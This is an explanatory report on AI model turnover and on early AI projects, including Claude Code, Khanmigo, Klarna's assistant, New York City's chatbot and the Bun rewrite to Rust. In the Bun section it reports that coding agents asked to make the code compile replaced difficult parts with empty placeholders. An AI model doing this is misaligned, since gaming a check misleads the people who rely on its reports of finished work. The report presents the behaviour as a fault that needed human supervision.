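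The web hosting company Vercel runs a gateway that passes applications' requests to models from many developers. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports that a model's half-life on the gateway is six weeks and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old. On the simplest reading, a model past its peak loses half of its share of the traffic every six weeks, so it would keep a quarter after twelve weeks and about 5 percent after six months. If all traffic follows this curve, about 63 percent of it goes to models less than two months old, which is consistent with the reported majority.

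A model's share of traffic can also halve without anybody leaving it. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) for July shows traffic, measured in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), growing 29 percent in a month. If every old application kept its model and all the growth came from new applications on new models, an old model's share would still halve in about twelve weeks at that rate. Growth at that pace would explain about half of the decline Vercel measured.

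Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* covers requests from working applications and agents, not ChatGPT conversations. It reports that Vercel's heaviest users send work to more than 30 different models on average. When one of these teams moves one kind of task to another model, it changes less than the half-life suggests.

Price drives much of the movement between models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of cheap models, rose from under 1 percent of the gateway's tokens in April to second place in July, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*. Most of that growth came from consumer products such as personal assistants. Vaughan-Nichols reported in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026) that by August, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, handled 56 percent of tokens but accounted for only 14 percent of estimated spending. An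 insurer's claims department probably changes models more slowly than makers of consumer apps do.

Databricks, which sells data software to large companies, publishes similar figures from thousands of businesses. Le Fil IA's *En entreprise, la fidélité aux modèles d'IA ne dure que quelques semaines* (2026), an article written by AI agents, summarises them. In six weeks from late September, Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 7.2 to 38 percent of the tokens that went to proprietary models, while Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 5.5 to 0.6 percent. Yet Fable 5.1 led Databricks's own coding benchmark, with a success rate of 96 percent against 89 percent for Opus 5.5, though it cost $7.47 a task and Opus 5.5 cost $1.62. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna matched Opus 5.5's success rate at five cents a task.

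Customers often leave a model for one that is cheaper and slightly worse. In *The AI Colander*, the investor Tunguz (2026) calculates that the average frontier model keeps its lead for 41 days. But he also found that 84 percent of the tokens in a sample from OpenRouter, a model gateway, went to models below the state of the art. For these users, progress mostly lowers the price of work that models could already do. Turnover figures therefore show that companies can switch models quickly when it is worthwhile, but they are poor evidence that a new model has fixed the flaw holding a project back.

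*State of AI* (2026), a study of more than 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter (unrelated to the annual State of AI Report), found groups of early users who stayed with a model far longer than those who came later. *The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect*, from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, explains that the model was the first to solve these users' problem, so they had no reason to look further. The same pattern would appear if they had built so much around the model that leaving became difficult. A builder would welcome the first explanation and worry about the second, but data on who stayed cannot distinguish them.

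### What a change of model breaks

A programmer can change the model name in an application within a minute, but anything that depends on the old model's behavior can cause problems.

| Part of the system | After a change of model |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Wording that suited the old model may work badly |
| Output format | A program that reads the replies may fail if they look different |
| Tool calls | The model may pick other tools or fill in their fields differently |
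| Automatic tests | Tests that expect exact wording reject good answers |
| Cost and speed | The new model may charge more or write more per task |
| Company records | Unchanged |
| Test files with known answers | Unchanged, though they may become too easy |
| Connections to other systems | Mostly unchanged |
| Staff knowledge | Knowledge of the work keeps its value, but tricks for the old model lose theirs |

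*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same easy programming problems. The share of replies that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent because the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code. Once the researchers removed the marks, the June version did at least as well as the March version. Software that ran the replies directly would have failed much more often after the upgrade.

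Prompts do not transfer well either. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts, such as spacing, capitalization and separators. These changes could shift accuracy on a task by as much as 76 percentage points, and how well a layout worked on one model only weakly predicted how well it worked on another. They tested open models from 2023, which were more fragile than today's. Still, the Princeton study of agent reliability found that even recent models differ widely in how well they handle reworded instructions.

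The working time needed to switch models is easier to survey. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports answers that the news site VentureBeat collected in October from people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Forty-seven percent of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a working system during the past year while keeping the rest of the application. Of those, 70 percent needed a few weeks or more of extra engineering, 36 percent needed more than a month, and 13 percent needed almost none. These engineering figures leave out companies that considered the work involved and kept their existing model.

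In February 2026 the software company Zapier surveyed 542 senior US executives about changing their main AI supplier, a bigger step than changing models. According to AI Founders' *Four Labs Shipped New Models in One Week. Switching Still Isn't Safe* (2026), 89 percent thought they could do it within a month, but 58 percent of those who had tried said the move had failed or taken far more effort than expected. Zapier sells software that works with many suppliers, so it benefits if customers fear dependence on one.

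A team that pays weeks of work for every change should not take every new model. Suppose a change costs s engineer-weeks, and each week of lag behind the newest model adds v engineer-weeks to the weekly cost of using an old one. If the team upgrades every T weeks, its average weekly cost is

s/T + vT/2

which is lowest at T = √(2s/v). If s is 4 and v is 0.02, the team should upgrade every 20 weeks, so it would adopt about one in three of the models that take the lead. If good tests and a clean design cut the cost of a change to half a week, it should upgrade every seven weeks, and its average weekly cost falls from 0.4 engineer-weeks to 0.14. That saving is the practical benefit of a high upgrade capture, and it comes from work on the replaceable design, not from a better forecast.

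Gateways help with the easy part of switching models. For example, Vercel now lets programmers put an alias in their code and decide elsewhere which model it stands for. AI Founders' *Vercel's Virtual Models Free You From the Lab* (2026) warns that the alias belongs to Vercel, so users depend on the gateway instead of the model's developer. The article also advises companies to pin the alias to the exact model they tested, which is sensible because otherwise an untested upgrade can reach customers.

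Developers also retire old models, so a company cannot put off an upgrade forever. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025, less than five months after releasing it. Anthropic's policy that year was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. That leaves little time to spare for the third of companies that need more than a month to make a change. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep it as long as it likes, but has to maintain it.

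### Scaffolds from one generation to the next

Cherny estimates that a scaffold improves performance by 10 to 20 percent until the next model removes the gain. This also implies a limit on how long a team should spend building one. If "performance" means the time horizon, that gain equals 0.14 to 0.26 doublings, or two to four weeks of progress at METR's latest rate. A team that needs two months to build such a scaffold would reach the same horizon sooner by waiting for better models.

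Cherny has not published measurements behind the estimate, and in at least one well-documented case a scaffold helped much more. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes special commands that help a model find and edit files in large programs. GPT-4 Turbo solved 18 percent of 300 real programming problems with these commands, against 11 percent with only an ordinary command line. On METR's curve with a slope of 1, that corresponds to a horizon 1.8 times as long, or about six months of progress at the original rate of one doubling every seven months, so the commands were well worth building for a team in 2024.

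The advantage of SWE-agent's special tools then shrank, much as Cherny describes. In 2025 members of the same group released mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of code and gives the model only the command line. With Claude Sonnet 4 it solved about 65 percent of SWE-bench Verified, within a few points of the full SWE-agent's score with that model. The group attributes this to more capable models no longer needing most of those tools.

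This case may exaggerate how fast scaffolds lose their value elsewhere. Developers train models heavily on command-line programming, so models soon learn to do what the special commands once did for them. Few developers train models on one insurer's claim files, so a scaffold for that work may last through several model generations, or until a developer decides to train models for insurance work.

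Whether a part survives also depends on its purpose. Cherny advises giving the model tools instead of detailed instructions, according to Stellar Moments' *Head of Claude Code* (2026), and even mini-SWE-agent has to run the model's commands and return the results. A better model removes the need to split long claim files, but a program that fetches the right policy supplies information that no model can work out for itself. A $5,000 cap on the agent's payouts limits the damage from a mistake, and it becomes more useful as the company gives the agent more to do. Checking each quotation against the policy text is an intermediate case. The company can drop the check once the error rate has stayed low for long enough, though it costs so little to run that the company may never want to.

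Even a scaffold that is soon replaced can save more time than it took to build. If it takes 200 hours to build and saves claims handlers 150 hours a month, it makes up for the build time in six weeks.

### Surveys of abandoned projects

*The GenAI Divide*, published in July 2025 by an MIT group called Project NANDA, became famous for its finding that 95 percent of organisations get no return from generative AI. The group interviewed people from 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects. Sixty percent of organisations had looked into a tool built for a specific task, 20 percent had run a pilot and 5 percent had put one into use. About a quarter of those that ran a pilot therefore succeeded, so news reports were wrong to say, as they often did, that 95 percent of pilots fail. About 40 percent of organisations reached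 regular use of general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

Project NANDA's sample was small, and people who answer surveys at conferences are not typical managers. The group looked for measurable effects about six months after a pilot, so it would have missed a project that first showed results in its second year. It blamed most failures on tools that do not remember feedback or adapt to a company's way of working. Later models might well fix that flaw. However, Project NANDA develops technology for networks of AI agents, so it has an interest in this diagnosis.

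A survey of more than 1,000 people at companies in North America and Europe, published in early 2025 by the research firm S&P Global Market Intelligence, found that 42 percent of companies had abandoned most of their AI projects before putting them into use, up from 17 percent a year earlier. The average company had dropped 46 percent of its early trials. The 42 percent includes both firms that dropped their only project and firms that cancelled nine out of ten, and the rise may also reflect a rush of beginners in 2024. But abandonment rose even though models improved a great deal over that year, which is some evidence against the expectation that better models will rescue struggling projects.

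Surveys in 2026 covered regret and switching more than outright failure. The software company Dataiku and the Harris Poll questioned 600 chief information officers. AI Founders reports that 74 percent regretted at least one major choice of AI supplier or platform in the previous eighteen months, and that 55 percent had already changed their main language model at least once, mostly to save money. Dataiku sells a platform for using several models, so it also gains if customers avoid relying on one. These figures don't measure regret about starting early, since a manager who would now pick a cheaper model may still be glad that the project began when it did.

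None of these surveys can show whether the companies would have done better to wait, because they don't compare them with similar companies that waited. Suppose a pilot costs $100,000 and a success is worth $3 million. If only 5 percent of pilots succeed, the average company still gains $50,000. If the same companies had waited a year, better models might have raised the success rate to 8 percent and the average gain to $140,000, or the loss of their head start might have lowered the success rate to 4 percent and the average gain to $20,000. The early starters' failure rate in a survey would be 95 percent in both cases.

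Counting every abandoned project as a failure also misclassifies good decisions to stop. If an insurer spends $20,000 on a pilot and learns that the agent can't read handwritten reports, the pilot was worthwhile, because the insurer avoids a much larger loss. On the other hand, surveys of returns to the company leave out the effects of errors on customers, so a project that appears successful may have done more harm than good.

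An organisation with many candidate projects could get better evidence than a survey provides. A large insurer with 20 ideas could pick ten at random to start now, start the other ten a year later, and compare costs and results three years from now. It would have to account for what the second group learned from the first, which would make waiting look better than it would be for a company with no earlier projects to learn from.

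### Firms that cut investment after 2022

Gandhi and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing whether firms wait. They compared firms by how much of their staff's work generative AI could affect, and found that the more exposed firms reduced investment after the public launch of a generative AI assistant in late 2022. They interpret this as managers putting off spending they could not undo because they did not yet know how AI would change their business. Tewari cites the finding as evidence for the option to wait.

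The timing fits, but other things also changed in late 2022. US interest rates were rising at their fastest pace in decades, and many technology firms were cutting back after expanding too much during the pandemic. Technology, finance and professional services employ many people whose work AI can affect, so firms exposed to AI would probably have behaved differently from factories and restaurants even if nobody had released a chatbot.

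AI could also have lowered investment without creating uncertainty. A firm that expects to need fewer office workers has less reason to lease and equip offices. A firm whose customers can now get the same service from a chatbot, such as an online homework service, may invest less because it expects to shrink. Companies also usually record fees for rented models as running costs, not investment. A firm that cancelled a new data centre and spent the money on rented models would therefore seem to be holding back on AI, even though it was still spending the money on it.

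The explanations lead to different predictions. If firms were waiting, the cuts should be deepest in spending that is hard to reverse, such as buildings and custom software, and investment should recover as the effects of AI become clearer. If high interest rates were the cause, indebted firms should cut the most, whether or not AI affects their work. If firms expected to need fewer people, hiring should fall along with investment and stay low. Even proof that firms were waiting would not show whether they were right to wait. To learn that, economists would have to compare the firms' later profits with those of similar firms that kept investing.

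## Projects started before the models were ready

Economists will need years of data to compare firms that waited for better models with similar firms that did not. Histories of single projects are weaker evidence, but they are already available and include details that surveys leave out, such as which flaw a team expected to disappear and who bore the consequences while it lasted. Claude Code, Khan Academy's AI tutor, Klarna's customer-service assistant and New York City's business chatbot were all first built on models from 2023 and 2024. The rewrite of Bun, a large program for software developers, began only in 2026, when a model could do most of the work.

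### Claude Code

Boris Cherny started Claude Code in September 2024, more or less by accident. He wanted to learn how to send requests to Anthropic's models, so he built a small chat program that ran in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. He then let the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, run commands on his computer. When he asked what music he was listening to, it wrote a script that got the answer from his music player.

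The program could hardly write code at that stage. In Versolexis's transcript, Cherny describes using it to run Git, which programmers use to store the history of their changes. He gave it to his team two days after building the first version, and his colleagues first used it to write small automatic tests, where a mistake does little harm. By late 2024, so many employees used it every day that Dario Amodei asked whether managers were forcing them to.

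Claude Code was useful for some jobs before any model could do the job that later made it famous. If progress had stopped that winter, Anthropic would have lost a few months of a small team's work but still had a useful tool.

Cherny says the team expected the models to become good at coding, but that "it wasn't obvious". They did within about fourteen months. Between February and November 2025, Claude Code went from writing a small part of Cherny's code to writing all of it, and the time horizon of Anthropic's best model rose from one hour to more than five.

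Because the team started early, it has had to rewrite the program repeatedly. Cherny agrees that at least 80 percent of the code is less than a couple of months old, and the team adds or removes tools every few weeks. Some features exist only because of a temporary weakness in the models. One is plan mode, which adds a single sentence telling the model not to code yet, so that it discusses its approach first. Cherny wrote plan mode in half an hour, and by early 2026 he thought users might stop needing it within a month.

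The display also changed as models improved. In mid-2025 the program had to list every file the model opened, because the model often opened the wrong one and the user had to catch the mistake. Once better models made that rare, the team hid the list, but users objected and the team added a setting to bring it back. Cherny also once predicted that something better would replace the terminal in about three months, but people still use it. Even the program's makers, who see new models before anyone else, could not predict well which parts would last.

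They mostly gained users. *How Claude Code is built* (2025) reports annualized revenue of more than $500 million within months of the general release in May 2025, with usage up more than tenfold in three months. Fortune (2026) found that engineers were using it widely even at Microsoft, which sells a rival product. Some people were using the programming tool to monitor tomato plants or recover wedding photographs, so Anthropic made Cowork, a version for people who don't program.

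Cherny's team built Cowork in about ten days, largely with Claude Code, which makes it harder to judge how much Anthropic's head start was worth. Anthropic took more than a year to learn what users wanted, but a competitor who guessed this, or looked at Anthropic's product, could presumably build a copy about as quickly as Cherny's team built the original.

Anthropic also had an advantage that few other builders have. According to Station F's *Boris Cherny, Anthropic* (2026), the team Cherny joined worked between product and model development, and part of its job was to find products that could produce the signals needed to improve the models. A company that owns its model can direct training towards the flaw that holds its product back. Cherny's advice to founders comes from that position, but most founders build on another company's model and have to hope that company considers the flaw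 important.

### Khan Academy's AI tutor

Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free lessons online, had early access to GPT-4 and launched its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in 2023. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, predicted that such tutors would transform education. Khanmigo was known to be weak at mathematics, and Khan Academy warned users that it could make mistakes. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that it still got simple subtractions wrong. Khan Academy then had the tutor send numerical problems to a calculator, so part of the fix did not depend on a better model. In the meantime, students were exposed to errors that children who need a tutor are poorly equipped to notice.

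The errors turned out not to be the main obstacle. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year randomised trial in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. These schools already gave students who were behind in mathematics a daily small-group session of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions practising on Khan Academy, with Khanmigo available beside every exercise. The other grades kept their usual mix of teaching, worksheets and, in most schools, other practice software.

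The tutor asked guiding questions and withheld answers. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment that supports this design. High-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version that behaved like a tutor avoided this harm.

Scores in the chosen grades rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd or 53rd. For students who took part for a whole year, the researchers estimate a gain of 0.14 standard deviations in the second year. But earlier research on Khan Academy without an AI tutor had found similar gains per hour of practice, and the trial mostly added practice, about 30 minutes a week.

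The message logs from the second year explain why the tutor probably contributed little:

| What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Students who messaged the tutor at least once | 96% |
| Practice days on which the median student messaged it | 33% |
| Sessions with a mistake in which the median student messaged it | 17% |
| Messages that were bare answers to the tutor's own questions | 39% |
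| Messages that were clicks on a suggested prompt | 24% |
| Messages with a mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |

Some of the other messages asked for jokes or an essay about the history of pizza. During the second year, practice time among students still in the programme rose from 42 to 48 minutes a week, but the number of conversations stayed at about 2.6 a week. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically when a page loaded, but the researchers detected no change in how often students wrote to it.

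Nearly every student tried the tutor and few made a habit of it, which could also mean that it wasn't very helpful. In that case a better model might have kept them. A smaller experiment in the same district is some evidence against this. It tested both access to an AI tutor and a requirement to use it after mistakes. Students with its help did better on the next question, although the effect on a test a week later was small and uncertain. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor is "ready to go" for a keen student but that most students don't use it that way. LA School Report describes a different AI tutoring programme in which students spent about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, when schools expected an hour.

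The tutor's total benefit is roughly the number of times students use it multiplied by how much each use helps. Doubling the quality of every conversation would have done no more than doubling usage from 17 percent to 34. Model developers were working on quality, but waiting for their next release would not have increased usage. Khan now calls the tutor a "non-event" for most students, and his organisation has redesigned it to take part in students' practice without being asked.

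In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan says he wants to anchor on 0.14 and stresses that Khan Academy neither designed nor ran the study. That number fairly describes the whole programme for students who stayed in it. But the trial had no group that practised on Khan Academy with the tutor switched off, so nobody can say exactly how much the tutor added.

Starting early taught Khan Academy that students rarely ask for help. But it could have learned this long before 2026 from a few weeks of logs in a few classrooms.

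### Klarna's customer-service assistant

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, launched an assistant based on OpenAI's models in February 2024. It announced that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two thirds of its customer chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. According to Perspective AI's *Klarna AI Customer Service*, Klarna also claimed that customers got an answer in under two minutes instead of eleven, that repeat inquiries fell by 25 percent, and that it expected an extra $40 million in profit that year.

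Klarna bet that an assistant that handled most chats well would soon let it run with far fewer people. Unlike the other early starters, it did not present its assistant as a weak product that later models would fix, and no flaw appears in these figures. Chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski hoped to go from 3,800 employees to 2,000, Finextra reported. The workforce had already shrunk from 5,000 in a year because Klarna did not replace people who left.

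Much of the decline in Klarna's headcount came before the assistant's launch, although journalists often credited the assistant with it. Fortune (2024) noted that headcount had fallen by about a quarter by the end of 2023, and a Klarna spokesperson said AI did not directly explain the drop.

The figure of 700 also needs care. At eleven minutes each, the 2.3 million chats would have taken people about 420,000 hours, or a month's work for some 2,600 people. To get 700, Klarna must have assumed that an agent handles nearly four chats at once or that many of the chats were much shorter. The comparison of two minutes with eleven may also be misleading if people got the harder cases.

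In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna was hiring again so that customers could always reach a person. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes a trial in which people work from home and log in when they choose, which he called "an Uber-type of setup". He hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna still used through outside firms. The new hiring was therefore partly a change in who employed the human agents, and Klarna kept using the assistant. A year after the 700 claim, Klarna had put two thirds of its chats through AI but still needed a few thousand people for the rest, along with whatever else those agents did.

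Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* puts the assistant's work at the equivalent of more than 850 agents by early 2026, about a fifth more than at launch. In *Klarna's AI Customer Service Roadmap*, Wilson (2026) describes the resulting arrangement, in which AI handles routine contacts and people handle complicated or sensitive ones. Klarna's slogan was "AI gives us speed. Talent gives us empathy," as quoted by CX Dive.

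Models improved greatly over those two years, but the assistant's share of the work grew only modestly. Klarna's total number of chats may have changed too, so the comparison is rough. Better models can probably take on more of the complicated disputes, but they can't do much about customers who want to speak to a person because the matter is upsetting. Because of that mistake, customers got worse service and Klarna had to recruit again. The system still saved labour from the first month, and that part of the project did not depend on a forecast of better models.

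### New York City's business chatbot

In autumn 2023, New York City put a chatbot on its website to answer questions from small business owners. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and used material from more than 2,000 city web pages. The city warned on the page that the chatbot might produce "incorrect, harmful or biased" content.

Reporters from two non-profit newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, tested New York City's chatbot the following March. It said that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. With rare exceptions for the vouchers, all of these are illegal in New York. Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City’s AI chatbot* that the Associated Press then got answers suggesting that an employer may fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, and that a restaurant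 may serve cheese a rat has nibbled.

Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online. "Anyone that knows technology knows this is how it's done," he said, and he promised to fix the problems and have "the best chatbot system on the globe". His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared it to MapQuest, an early website for driving directions, which made bad mistakes at first and is now "almost perfected". The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) records both remarks. It also quotes the city's commissioner for small businesses, who said that month that government must not "lose that kind of trust even one time".

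The comparison with MapQuest leaves out how users discover a mistake. A driver with wrong directions arrives at the wrong place and knows it within the hour. A landlord who turns away a tenant on the chatbot's advice may never learn that the advice was wrong, and the tenant doesn't know a chatbot was involved.

The city first strengthened its warning, telling users to check every answer against the links and not to treat any answer as legal or professional advice. But when The Markup asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, the chatbot said yes. The city later improved some answers and seemed to limit which questions the chatbot would take. In March 2025 it added general information about city services.

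By the end of 2025 the project was more than two years old. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found the chatbot still in its test phase, with no plan to leave it. When the auditors asked how a business should dispose of its trash, the chatbot refused to answer, but it gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question word for word. A question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" failed, while one about a "5 year old kid" worked. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result. In one sample, the chatbot did not answer 23 of the 48 questions it should have answered, including who the mayor was.

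These failures differ from those of 2024, when the chatbot confidently stated falsehoods. A good 2025 model would be unlikely to fail because of capital letters or a mayor's name. When the chatbot refused a question, it said its knowledge covered only city government, so the fault probably lay in whatever sorted questions by topic, and a newer underlying model would not have corrected it.

The city and its auditors disagreed about how often the chatbot was right. The city's technology office claimed more than 95 percent accuracy and almost no hallucinations. The auditors recalculated accuracy using every question users had asked, and got between 84.8 and 92.7 percent for August 2025. They also pointed out that 50 of the 70 people who rated an answer in July and August rated it badly. The office replied that negative ratings came to about 2 percent of all answers, which is the same 50 ratings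 divided by more than 2,200 questions. The auditors' figure exaggerates the problem, since annoyed users are more likely to leave a rating, while the office's figure counts everyone who left no rating as satisfied. A sample of answers graded by someone who knows city law would have settled the matter, but the city does not appear to have shown its auditors one in two years.

The next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and said that ending it could save about half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) adds that a member of his transition team had noticed the newsrooms' reports. By 4 February the city had taken the chatbot down. City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) described the same administration taking up AI by July. Any tool it builds now can start on a 2026 model,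 and little from the chatbot seems likely to improve it except the long list of questions people asked.

### The Bun rewrite

Bun is a program that runs software written in JavaScript, the main language of the web. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release computer memory by hand. Mistakes in doing so caused leaks and crashes that he was tired of fixing. Another language, Rust, prevents many such mistakes automatically. But Bun had 535,496 lines of code, and Sumner didn't translate them because he estimated that three engineers who knew Bun well would need about a year, with no other improvements in the meantime.

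In May 2026 Sumner decided to spend a week finding out whether Anthropic's newest model could translate Bun into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the next eleven days. He spent three hours with the model writing a guide to the translation, then tried translating three of the 1,448 files. After that, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, some writing code and others looking for faults in it. The first complete version had about 16,000 compile errors, which the agents fixed piece by piece. The work cost about $165,000 at public prices.

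The agents needed supervision. Early on, they undid one another's work because they shared one store of files. Later, when Sumner asked them to make the code compile, some replaced the difficult parts with empty placeholders. Each time, he changed the instructions and restarted the agents.

He could trust the result because Bun already had automatic tests with more than a million checks. The tests were written in a different language from Bun, so they worked on the Rust version without changes, and all of them passed before he merged the new code. Sumner lists 19 new bugs that the tests missed, which people found afterwards and the team fixed. In one, the two languages treated an almost identical line differently, so a step silently disappeared from the finished program but not from the version developers test with.

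An attempt with AI one year earlier would have run into most of the problems that this one avoided. In spring 2025 the best models had time horizons of one or two hours, and METR's trial found that experienced developers worked more slowly with AI on projects they knew well, which was Sumner's situation. Cherny recalls that even in the second half of that year the model often read the wrong files and needed watching, which nobody could do for 64 agents. Sumner also relied on a new Claude Code feature for coordinating many agents, which he says he would otherwise have had to build himself. Two years earlier, models had time horizons of minutes, and the project would have been infeasible.

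Doing the rewrite by hand earlier would have gained little, which makes this a very clear case for the wait calculation. Three engineers who started in May 2025 and kept to the schedule would have finished in May 2026, the same month as Sumner. They would probably have finished later. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that a rewrite has to catch up with whatever the team adds to the old program in the meantime, and that a nine-month estimate can easily turn into eighteen months.

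Sumner did not wait on purpose, though, and the delay left Bun's users with the leaks and crashes for longer. The gain from waiting also depended on the tests, which the team had written over several years for other reasons. Without the tests, the same project would have got a million lines of Rust in eleven days with no way to know whether they worked.

This account calls for some caution because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner works there and used a model that the public could not yet buy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'*, also warns against treating the rewrite as a business strategy, because Sumner is an exceptional programmer who knows the project better than anyone. But outsiders can check part of the account. Willison (2026) searched the copy of Claude Code on his computer and found 563 Rust file names from the new Bun,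 so Anthropic was running it in a very widely used product.

### Who paid for the errors

| Project | Who bore the errors | Could they spot them? | Could the maker reverse it? | Did the obstacle lie in the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic's programmers, then other programmers | Usually, by reading and running the code | Yes, at any time | Mostly |
| Khanmigo | Students | Often not | Yes | The arithmetic did, the low use mostly did not |
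| Klarna's assistant | Customers | Sometimes | Partly, after staff had left | Partly |
| New York's chatbot | Business owners, their workers and tenants | Seldom | Yes, but not the harm | At first, less so later |
| Bun in Rust | Users of Bun and Claude Code | Crashes yes, subtler faults less so | Yes, the old version still existed | Yes, until 2026 |

A project can be easy for its maker to reverse but hard for the people it affects. New York could have switched its chatbot off on the day The Markup's first report appeared, at almost no cost, but a business owner who had fired a worker on its advice could not undo that so easily. Sumner's rewrite was a hundred times larger as a piece of engineering, but it was easier to reverse for both its maker and its users, because anyone who hit a bug could keep using the old version.

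The city called the chatbot a "pilot beta product" in a statement to Engadget (2024). Pilots are supposed to be limited, but this one was open to every business owner in New York. The city also said the site had already given thousands of people accurate answers. That is probably true, and it counts in the chatbot's favor because correct answers save business owners time. But the accurate answers often didn't help the people harmed by the wrong ones, such as a worker whose employer keeps the tips.

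Adams argued that letting users find the faults is how technology improves. That was true of Claude Code. When Cherny once hid part of the display from his colleagues, they "revolted", in his word, within a day. But the method works only when users can see a fault. A restaurant owner might doubt the answer about the cheese, but the answer about tips is plausible and welcome, so the owner has little reason to question it. Users asked the city's chatbot 2,200 questions in July and August 2025. If the auditors' accuracy range held for both months, between 160 and 330 of those questions got a faulty answer or none, but only 50 people complained, so the city learned nothing from most of the errors.

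A disclaimer doesn't solve this. An owner who checks every answer, as instructed, has to read the page that the chatbot was meant to save him from reading, and one who doesn't check takes a risk he can't estimate. The disclaimer also does nothing for workers and tenants, who never see it. Julia Stoyanovich, who directs a centre for responsible AI at New York University, called the city's approach "reckless and irresponsible". Jevin West of the University of Washington said that people trust government advice more than a company's, which makes a wrong answer more dangerous.

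New York could have learned with less risk by having the city employees who answer businesses' questions use the chatbot to draft replies, which they would then correct. The errors would have reached people paid to know the rules, and each correction would have given the city a test question with a known answer. Los Angeles was more cautious at the time. Its chatbots did not use language models and answered from material that staff had selected. This kept them from inventing laws but made the service much narrower.

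The claims company is more like New York than Anthropic. Its claimants can't see the policy clause that the agent misread, and a refusal may look reasonable to them. If the company deploys early, its users will not find the agent's errors.

### Finding out whether a better model would help

In all five histories, models improved about as fast as optimists had hoped, or faster. The projects fared differently largely because of other obstacles, which teams often discovered late. Some teams would have benefited from an old software design technique, in which a person does the model's job to test whether the product then works.

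In 2023, Khan Academy could have had mathematics teachers answer students through the tutor's chat window in a few classrooms, without telling the students. If students had still written to the tutor after only one in six of their mistakes, no model would have been good enough, because they already had a real teacher to write to. New York could have had an employment lawyer answer its chatbot's questions for a week. The lawyer's correct answers would have confirmed that the obstacle was accuracy, and the lawyer would have noticed which questions the city's web pages left unanswered.

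The trick doesn't show a team what the product will cost to run, and a person behind the screen can't imitate the instant replies that made Klarna's assistant popular. It would also have misled Klarna if customers had guessed they were talking to a person, because some of them wanted that. But it is nearly ideal for the claims company. Experienced handlers can write the drafts the agent is meant to write one day, and the company can see whether insurers use them. If insurers rewrite even those drafts, or won't let outsiders prepare decisions, the company won't gain a customer even after eighteen months of progress in models.

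### Which histories get written

Five projects are too few to calculate a success rate, and they are not a fair sample, because failed projects are less likely to leave a public record. Suppose 100 teams start early and five succeed. If all five give interviews and one in twenty of the failures leaves a public record, a reader will find about ten histories, half of them successes, when the true success rate was 5 percent.

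Abandoned projects leave few records because nobody has a reason to write them. If Sumner's week-long test had failed, he would probably have deleted the files and gone back to fixing leaks, and there would be no article about it. Other people may have tried the same thing with a different program that month and given up. Cherny openly says that about half his ideas are bad and that most of the many designs his team tried for one small animation never reached users. But people invite him to speak because of Claude Code, and they don't invite equally able engineers whose models never improved at the right task.

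Successful founders also simplify their stories. At a Fortune conference in June 2026, Cherny said that the Bun rewrite had taken six days, and Lichtenberg, reporting on the talk, named the model as Claude Opus 4.8. Sumner, who did the work, says it took eleven days, much of it with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. The mistakes are small and probably innocent, but they made the rewrite sound nearly twice as fast as it was and left out that the model was not yet on sale.

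The recorded failures are also a skewed sample. New York's is the best documented because a public body has auditors and two newsrooms kept testing the chatbot. A private insurer whose chatbot gave equally bad advice for two years might have withdrawn it quietly, and nobody outside would know how often it had been wrong. The record of Khan Academy's tutor is unusually reliable because Khan Academy opened its data to economists who had randomly assigned the grades. The result was less flattering than Khan Academy had hoped.
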